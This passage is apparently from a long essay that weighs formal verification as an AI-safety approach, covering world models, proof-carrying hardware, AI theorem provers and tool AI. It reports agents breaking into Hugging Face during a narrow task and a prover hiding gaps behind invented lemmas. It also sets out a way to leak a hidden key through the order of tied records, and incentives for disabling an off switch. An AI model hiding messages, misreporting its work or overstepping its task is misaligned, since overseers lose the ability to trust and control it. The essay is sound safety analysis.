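Each line with a "max" can double the number of cases, so 100 such lines could produce 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Verification tools can skip many of them, but not nearly enough to verify a language model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argued in his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large.

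Rounding adds to the difficulty. Proofs are simpler if we treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format has no room for the last digit. As a result,

(2048 + 1) − 2048 = 0, but (2048 − 2048) + 1 = 1

and the answer depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs that ignore rounding completely irrelevant to the real network. For small networks that goes too far, since a proof can include a margin for the error at every step. In a network with many layers, though, the margins pile up until the limits are useless.

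Better tools may reduce both problems, but people will still have to decide what to prove. To use Hatfield-Dodds's example, one could prove that a model's token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would take a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. A simple substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system looks for ways around it.

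### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, who is better known as Davidad, and his co-authors therefore don't insist on understanding the network. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

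They want guarantees of this kind because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. The world model could be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have checked or, most ambitiously, a model proven to follow from the laws of physics. The verifier may use testing, but only if people can calculate how much the tests leave uncovered.

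A world model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by the whole range of things they might do, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. Suppose a factory robot moves at speed v and can slow down at rate a. It needs a time of v/a to stop and travels v²/(2a) while braking. If a person may walk towards it at any speed up to w, the robot has to start braking while the person is still at least

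v²/(2a) + w · v/a

away. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second, and a person walking at up to 2 metres per second, that is 1.25 metres. Nobody has to predict where the person will go. But if somebody runs towards the robot, the assumption about w is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

The same approach fails for a chatbot. If the world model allows for everything readers might do with a text, it includes readers who use a true news report to mislead others, so hardly any text would pass.

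The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this comes to about 92% after a day. A proof can't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since people now have to be convinced that the world model is accurate. He would rather list the dangers and examine each one directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true.

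They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan in advance.

### The case for running only proven code

The more radical plan of Tegmark and Omohundro, to run powerful AI only as code that carries a proof of its own safety, depends on five claims:

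1. A powerful AI, or a person using one, will find and exploit any flaw in a system.
2. People can express what they want to prevent as precise rules, including rules for machines that act in the physical world.
3. AI can write code together with a proof that it obeys such rules.
4. AI can turn what a neural network has learned into code of this kind, so that nobody has to run the network itself.
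5. Hardware can refuse to run anything without a proof.

The claim that AI can write code that is proven correct was speculative in 2023. The projects in earlier sections now support it for programs of several thousand lines. Dickson (2024) expected roughly this in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He thought AI would help with proofs but much less with models of the physical world, on which experts have already spent millions of hours.

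Tegmark and Omohundro cite Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to show that every flaw matters. According to the theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that the axioms allow. They infer that, because a computer has only finitely many states, if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

If a single computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists in principle, since one could check every state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. When people and the physical world are involved, nobody has a complete list of axioms. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody can prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this is possible in theory, but they worry that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI could fake.

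Even some of the people most worried about AI don't ask for such a proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) answers no. It argues that any proof about an AI's behaviour could rest on a mistaken idea of how the world works, and that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle.

### Can precise rules cover the physical world?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, where the dangers are. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the total risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%, which would be well worth having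 but far from a guaranteed landing.

He also points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers use mathematical models of cars and bridges to get estimates rather than proofs. The bridge figures support his point, because better theory made collapses rare without eliminating them. Dickson is less fair when he suggests that advocates mostly want failure rates of zero, since the definition of guaranteed safe AI explicitly allows guarantees that only limit the probability of harm.

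The sharpest disagreement is about DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA with whatever sequence the user enters. Tegmark and Omohundro want them to operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body. Google researchers spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

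Omohundro answered that he had something much simpler in mind. The machine would make a sequence s only if an authority, such as a regulatory committee, had signed it:

make(s) → signed(s)

People would decide whether s is safe, and the proof would cover only the software and hardware that check the signature. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. One reader accused Dickson of attacking a straw man.

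That accusation is only partly fair. Tegmark and Omohundro did write that AI should not produce biological designs unless they were provably safe for humans, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes an example that requires checking that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have a strong case against these proposals. The signature rule withstands their objections because it requires no theorem about biology. For the same reason, it can't stop a committee from approving a dangerous sequence by mistake.

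Even the modest version takes careful work, as the existing system SecureDNA shows. It lets synthesisers compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences while keeping both secret. Its cryptography already had a rigorous proof. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examines the protocols built on top of that cryptography, using a tool that works out every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network.

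They found that the database's servers never verified which machine was connecting to them. If a machine connected to a compromised server, an attacker could impersonate that machine and get around the query limits that help keep the database secret. SecureDNA has since adopted a corrected protocol that the team proposed and checked with the same tool. People are bad at spotting such mistakes unaided. In 1995 a similar tool exposed a flaw in a well-known protocol that experts had overlooked for 17 years.

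Sherman and colleagues did not examine the biology. Dangerous sequences have too many working variants to list them all, so someone has to choose which to include. They note that a malicious customer could order from a laboratory that doesn't screen, which no proof about SecureDNA can prevent.

### Turning a network into a program

If people can't verify a neural network, they could try to replace it with ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run that algorithm just as fast. They suggest getting the code either by having a language model write down what it has learned or by having a second AI study the first one's parameters. The second approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

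Tegmark described a small success in an early talk, *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add, then wrote the network's method as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that this method adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data.

Addition is an unusually favourable case because the specification is obvious. Tegmark's later example, a program that steers a rocket to a space station, is less favourable but still benefits from well-understood physics. Nobody could write a similar specification for translating a poem. A network that translates well may also have learned millions of small regularities instead of one compact algorithm, and a program containing them all could be almost as hard to verify as the network.

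In his 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark observed that cats can't code and that people can write down only a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at turning their knowledge into proven code. He offered no experiment to support this, and a comparison of two species is weak evidence.

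If he is right, the method will work best on the most dangerous systems, which people would have to build first. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that a system may need to be at least as capable as general AI before it can explain itself, and that by then it may be too late. Having a second AI analyse the network might avoid the problem, but only if interpretability tools become far more powerful before general AI arrives.

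### Hardware that checks for a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. Their scheme would place a check at every stage. Without a proof, AI chips would not run the design program, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. Each device would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

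Dickson asked how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so inspectors would need continuing access to the hardware and its designs. He also thought that users of an online chatbot couldn't tell whether a proof matched the system they were using. FlashProve has since made some progress on this, as it can show which model produced a reply.

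Devices that don't check anything are a bigger problem. The scheme needs a worldwide standard, and one country or manufacturer that ignored it could supply everyone who wanted to avoid the checks. When a critic asked Omohundro what would happen if a hostile AI built its own computers in a hidden place, he agreed that this was potentially a huge issue. His designs for a safe future require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous.

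### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the updated version of the programme's founding document, that the original plan from early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. The programme would develop a mathematical toolkit, specialised AI systems that could use it, and applications.

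In November 2025 the agency dropped its planned investment in the specialised systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved so quickly that a broader and more powerful toolkit would achieve more. In 2026 the programme shifted its applications mainly to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

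ARIA attributes the first change to progress in AI and says it still believes in the overall vision, so it isn't conceding that the critics were right. But the programme has moved towards the area where their objections are weakest, because a processor or a network protocol is much easier to model well than a power grid's customers or a human body.

### Can AI mathematicians help with alignment theory?

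Alignment theorists try to work out mathematically what a safe agent would be like, for example when a rational agent would let people switch it off. In Donald Hobson's proposal from the first section, people supply the definitions and a narrow prover supplies the theorems. The results are pure mathematics, so nobody has to model the physical world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system that deals only with a theorem prover would also know little about the outside world, which would limit its potential to seek power.

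Because proofs are easy to check, AI may become excellent at mathematics while it is still mediocre at judging safety. Researchers who start early could use that time to settle theoretical questions before more dangerous systems arrive.

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a lack of proving power is unlikely to be holding alignment theory back.

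Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0. People will press the off switch with probability p, and the agent can disable the switch, which lowers its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so it will disable the switch whenever p is greater than 0.1.

One possible remedy is to give the agent 10 for being switched off as well. Leaving the switch alone is now worth

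10(1 − p) + 10p = 10

which is more than 9 for every p. This proves that the agent never disables the switch, and any modern prover could do it in seconds.

But suppose the switch breaks by accident, and repairing it also lowers the agent's reward by 1. The agent gets 10 if it leaves the switch broken and 9 if it repairs it, so it won't repair it or go to any trouble to tell anyone. It meets the definition "never disables its off switch", but people wanted an agent they could switch off. If they require it to repair the switch too, they have to consider whether it might build a second machine with no switch. The hard part is finding a definition that covers all these cases and still lets the agent do useful work.

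A prover can help by testing definitions. Researchers could use it to search for an agent that meets a proposed definition but still gets out of control, much as Category Labs asks for counterexamples before it attempts a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases where two of them differ. But people have to decide which counterexamples matter, and they need some formal definition of "out of control" before the search can begin.

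Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that a system confined to mathematics would be powerful enough to make much difference. While one group uses such a system, another could build a general AI that acts on its own. Provers may also be less useful in a young field like alignment theory than in number theory, where they can build on many agreed definitions and results.

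AI provers don't seem to have discovered any well-known theorem about safe agents so far. The closest examples are results like the Lean proofs for FlashProve, which concern the cryptography around a model, not its goals. Even a good theorem would apply only to agents that fit its definitions, and current verification tools can't show that a frontier model with hundreds of billions of parameters fits them.

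## Does the plan need narrow AI, and can it replace general AI?

Donald Hobson's proposed prover would know little besides formal logic and would output only proofs that a small program can check. The strongest provers of late 2026 are general-purpose models with proof tools, so the plan, as people are carrying it out, doesn't depend on narrow AI. People can still limit these models to a narrow range of actions. Verified tools could take over some jobs from general AI, but probably not most of the jobs companies are building it for.

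### What narrowness was meant to buy

In the most cautious version, the prover runs on a sealed computer. People enter a theorem, the prover sends its proof to a checker, and the checker reports only "accepted" or "rejected" and deletes the proof. Unless the checker has a bug, even a hostile prover can't get a false theorem accepted. It can only withhold a proof it has found, and it can't persuade anyone because nobody reads what it writes.

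Such a system would be of limited use, because people would have to know exactly which theorem to ask about. For example, AI has since settled the Navier–Stokes problem, but this did not obviously make AI safer. To get verified software, people also have to let at least a program out of the box.

A prover can be narrow in three senses:

- Narrow training: it learns only from proofs, mathematics and code.
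- Narrow ability: it can't do much apart from proving theorems.
- Narrow permissions: it may be able to do many things, but the software around it accepts only a proof of the given theorem.

A system can limit what a model may change without narrowing the model's training or abilities. EasyProver, for example, runs Claude Fable 5, which has broad training and abilities, but Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so the model can change only the proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses markers in the file to show which parts the AI may edit.

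These rules restrict what a model can submit, but not what it does while it works. EasyProver's agents can run commands in a sandbox and start other agents, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which also had a narrow task, broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete it.

### Specialised provers against general-purpose models

At the beginning of 2026, specialised training still gave provers a clear advantage. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a score of 54.7% on PutnamBench for Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple program that returned Lean's error messages. Seed-Prover 1.5, which its developers had trained for formal proof, had scored 87.9%. Later that year, general-purpose models overtook the specialised provers on several tests:

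| Test | Specialised provers | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| FATE-X, 100 advanced algebra problems | Seed-Prover 1.5: 33; Leanstral 1.5: 34 | Claude Opus 4.5: 24; DeepSeek V4 Flash: 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90 |
| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | AlphaProof: 50 | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 64; GPT-5.6 Sol: 78 |
| Verina, 189 program-verification tasks | Goedel-Code-Prover: 68.8% | Claude Fable 5: 100%, including disproofs |
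| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | Goedel-Code-Prover: 62.3% | Claude Fable 5: 100%, including disproofs |

The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, also called h1, is a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean checks every edit. If the finished proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or the money runs out. Nobody tells it how to plan the proof or divide it into lemmas.

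The comparison isn't entirely fair to the specialised provers, because the general models are newer and the computing budgets differ. The general models' training data may also have included solutions to the 100 conjectures. It can't have included solutions to problems that were still open, and h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of the 236 open targets on which Moalla and colleagues tried their system.

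Some systems that compete with h1 are specialised in a different way, by making a general model follow a fixed plan. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, gives the coding tool Claude Code access to Lean, to a theorem search tool and to other models it can consult. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that the developers turned off internet search so the system couldn't look up solutions. For the hardest problem, they set up a special team of agents with a $1,000 budget. In h1, GPT-5.2 solved the same problem alone for $81.52.

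DeepMind also found that a general-purpose model could solve open mathematical problems without specialised AI. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus combines the general-purpose Gemini with the specialised AlphaProof and a search program that ranks unfinished proofs. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave those nine to a basic version with only Gemini and Lean, which solved them all, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. They see a general shift from specially trained systems to simple loops around general models. Aarhus University, where one of the researchers works, likewise says the strongest current systems are typically built on general frontier models.

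A specialised prover can still be useful as a tool for a general model. One of the nine problems, Erdős 125, concerns sums of numbers whose digits in base 3 or base 4 are all 0 or 1. In a sample run, Gemini divided the proof into four parts and AlphaProof proved three. Gemini then split the remaining part into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved those too. All 16 of h1's attempts at this problem failed because Lean ran out of time. But the full system also had the search program, so its success may not be due to AlphaProof alone.

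Results on real projects are more mixed. In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 gaps that people had left in the proofs of Lean projects. With 32 attempts at each gap, Gemini 3 Flash filled 20.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 filled 15.4%, and the small specialised model Kimina Prover filled 7.7%. A fixed list of Lean tactics, with no AI, filled 8.4%. Each approach filled some gaps that others missed. Provers trained on whole theorems are at a disadvantage here because filling a gap is a slightly different task. This is a general weakness of narrow training, since real projects keep producing tasks that the training didn't include.

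General models probably do well because finding a proof takes more than formal logic. Even the specialised prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) begins with a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean outline. A prover also has to search libraries, organise files and recover from mistakes, skills that general models learn from other work. Companies also spend far more on training general models than anyone spends on provers.

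The tools around the model still need to be specialised. On 100 Putnam problems, with the same budget of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 in the minimal agent and 69 in h1. Bad tools therefore probably explain part of general models' poor results at the start of the year. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such models, draws a similar lesson from Numina-Lean-Agent in *Import AI 442*. He says the right tools can bring out abilities a general model already has.

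Anyone who wants a prover with limited abilities can still use a weaker general model. DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheap and far from the frontier, and Serbanuta and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna, the weakest frontier model in their study, to prove most of the VeriContest theorems. A weaker model is less likely to escape its sandbox, although it can still do much more than write proofs.

### When the author's motives matter

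Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can validate a proof regardless of the goals of the AI that wrote it. Von Hippel makes the same point in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, where he describes his approach as "about the box, not the monster you put in it". If they are right, it hardly matters that the best provers are general rather than narrow.

A proof of a fixed theorem is correct if a sound checker accepts it. AlphaProof Nexus's failures show why this is useful. In a sample of them, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when it was prompted not to. It also relied on made-up lemmas that it described as established results. A human reader might have missed these gaps, but Lean doesn't accept a proof with a missing part.

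For programs, the author's motives matter wherever the specification leaves a choice. Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts staff records by age, and the specification doesn't mention ties. If 20 people are the same age, the program can list them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. Its choice of order can send a hidden 61-bit message to anyone who sees the list. Three such groups are enough to reveal a 128-bit encryption key, if the program can read the key. The proof that the list is sorted would still be valid. Requiring ties to be in alphabetical order would close this channel, provided no two people have the same name, but the people writing the specification would have to anticipate the problem.

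The checker gives even less protection for other outputs:

- **Specifications and definitions.** An AI system that proposes what to prove can leave out the condition that matters.
- **Explanations and advice.** Nothing checks them, and they can influence what people do next. Von Hippel considers this a serious risk when AI does research on its own, because important results can steer society.
- **Actions during the work.** A valid proof doesn't show whether the agent also attacked another computer while looking for it.
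- **Failures.** If a prover reports that it found no proof, the theorem may be false or too hard, or the prover may be holding something back.

With a general-purpose prover, people therefore have to write the specification or check it carefully, and confine the prover while it works. A prover with truly narrow abilities would be much easier to confine.

### Could verified tools replace general AI?

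In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that controllable tools could do much of what people want from superintelligence, including curing cancer and travelling to the stars, if people took the time to develop them. Such tools, called tool AI, do a particular job for a person and don't pursue goals of their own. Tegmark would use the most powerful neural networks to discover new algorithms, then turn these into verified programs and deploy only the programs.

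For verified tools to replace general AI, five things would have to be true:

1. Most of what people want from general AI can take the form of a program or a theorem.
2. People can specify these programs precisely.
3. Nobody has to build a dangerous system to produce them.
4. Companies and governments are willing to use the tools instead of general AI.
5. The tools don't turn into agents that act on their own.

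Miranda's optimistic case is that if most of what we care about can be expressed mathematically, many problems of oversight come down to asking the right question. Compression, cryptography and access control can be specified this way, but there is no such specification for a program that teaches a child or negotiates a contract, and these are the kinds of jobs people want general AI for.

Tegmark's plan also still involves building dangerous systems, because it relies on very powerful networks to discover the algorithms. It only avoids deploying them to the public. That would reduce the harm from misuse, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Thieves could also steal a network that its owner never planned to release.

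In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

He expects machine learning to beat explicit software at some tasks, so people will keep using learned systems and will have to deal with their risks. Tegmark's cancer example shows the problem. The best programs for predicting a protein's shape are neural networks, and nobody can write a specification for a correct prediction without already knowing the shape.

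Advocates of tool AI can reply, with good reason, that narrow learned tools could do much of the work that explicit software can't. This gives up part of their claim, because a network that only predicts protein shapes isn't verified, though it isn't general AI either. People can also put a verified checker around a learned system if its results are easy to check. A neural network could propose exam timetables, for example, and a verified program could reject any that give a student two exams at once. Even if the network is completely unreliable, no accepted timetable will contain a clash. The method doesn't work for medical diagnosis, because no program can quickly tell whether a diagnosis is right.

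Even if Tegmark is right that more intelligent networks will be better at turning their knowledge into code, a company that waits for verified tools may lose customers to one that doesn't. The plan therefore needs rules that hold back general AI, and better provers can't supply those rules.

**A tool becomes an agent in a loop.** According to Hatfield-Dodds, somebody will soon ask a helpful tool which action to take and connect its answers to a robot:

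```
while True:
    situation = read_sensors()
    action = tool("Which action is best now?", situation)
    carry_out(action)
```

The tool only answers questions, but the four lines together are an agent. This objection is strong against a tool that can answer any question, but much weaker against the finished programs in Tegmark's plan. Running a verified compression library in a loop only compresses more files, because the library contains no general intelligence that could choose actions.

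A pure prover lies somewhere in between. It can't say which action is best until somebody defines "best" and describes the world in formal terms. But once they have done this, they can ask it to prove

∃ a₁, …, aₙ : goal(result(start, a₁, …, aₙ))

which means that some sequence of actions leads from the current situation to the goal. A prover normally proves such a statement by giving the sequence, just as it had to supply x, y and z in the Putnam problem from 1988. The proof then contains a plan. AlphaProof Nexus has already done something similar in mathematics. DeepMind let it choose the step sizes of an optimisation algorithm, and it found a new choice together with a proof that the algorithm converges faster than people had been able to show.

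A prover is a safe tool partly because good formal models of the world are rare. Guaranteed safe AI would require people to build such models, and a hostile user could then use them to plan an attack.

The best provers are already agents running in loops, too. One successful proof in h1 took 95 hours of active work, and another took 1,123 rounds of summarising and restarting. This persistence clearly helps. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 83 of the FATE-X problems in h1, which doesn't let it stop early, and 73 in Claude Code, which had the same Lean tools and prompt but did let it stop early. Companies that sell provers therefore have a good reason to make them more like agents.

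Advocates can reply that the owner of a prover controls the loop it runs in. A company could offer a service that accepts only theorems, returns only proofs, and refuses suspicious requests. A verified monitor could also limit what any agent does, however that agent arose. These precautions are sensible but depend on narrow permissions, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove.

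### Does this work speed up general AI?

Proofs are good training material because checking them takes little compute, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Ganguly and colleagues built their 11,533 candidate statements about programs partly for this purpose. They can generate more without human experts, but haven't yet trained a model on them. If a model learns careful reasoning from proofs and also uses it for planning, programming or research, people trying to make AI safer may have helped to build dangerous general AI.

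How much of this happens is unclear. Seed-Prover 1.5 and h1 provide evidence of transfer in the other direction, from ordinary reasoning to formal proof. Von Hippel reports that most companies working on AI for mathematics believe that solving mathematics will let them solve everything else. He isn't convinced that training on competition problems will make models good enough even at writing verified software, which is much closer to those problems than most other tasks are.

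The tools may also help general AI without any training. Moalla and colleagues expect their lessons about harnesses to apply to other programming agents. Von Hippel's research programme includes giving models access to formal methods to improve their logical reasoning, even on tasks that nobody can specify formally. If this works, it will make general AI more capable.

A reader asked von Hippel whether this research could make misaligned agents better programmers. He replied that he expected AI to become superhuman at software engineering within two years, perhaps much sooner, and wasn't sure it would be any good at formal methods by then. He still wanted to push formal methods, but conceded that he might be "disastrously wrong".

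His argument is about which ability comes first. Suppose AI would otherwise become superhuman at programming in 24 months and good enough at verification in 30, so for six months people couldn't check its work. If research on verification brings the first date forward by 3 months and the second by 12, superhuman programming arrives after 21 months and verification after 18. People would have the check three months before they needed it, but also three months less to prepare in other ways. If the research brought both dates forward by the same amount, the gap would still be six months, but both would come sooner.

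Since that exchange in early 2026, general models have become very good at proofs without a separate effort to make them so. This strengthens the case for working on specifications, proof checkers and libraries, which people still lack, rather than training models on even more proofs. Training on proofs is also the work most likely to speed up general AI, while a better way to find out what a user wants from a payroll program is unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer.

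### What the more modest claim requires

Hatfield-Dodds himself supports verification as one part of a portfolio of safety work. That role doesn't require verification to compete with learned systems at every task, developers to stop building general AI, or the prover to be narrowly trained.

The plan requires some important programs whose specifications people can write and check, someone to pay for the proofs and keep them up to date, and users who install the verified versions. If the prover is a capable general model, people also have to confine it, and they can't rely on its own proofs to do that until someone has checked the statements it proved. Other people have to keep working on problems the proofs don't cover, such as whether the model that writes them is trying to deceive anyone. If a company cut that work because its software was "verified", the proofs could leave everyone less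 safe.
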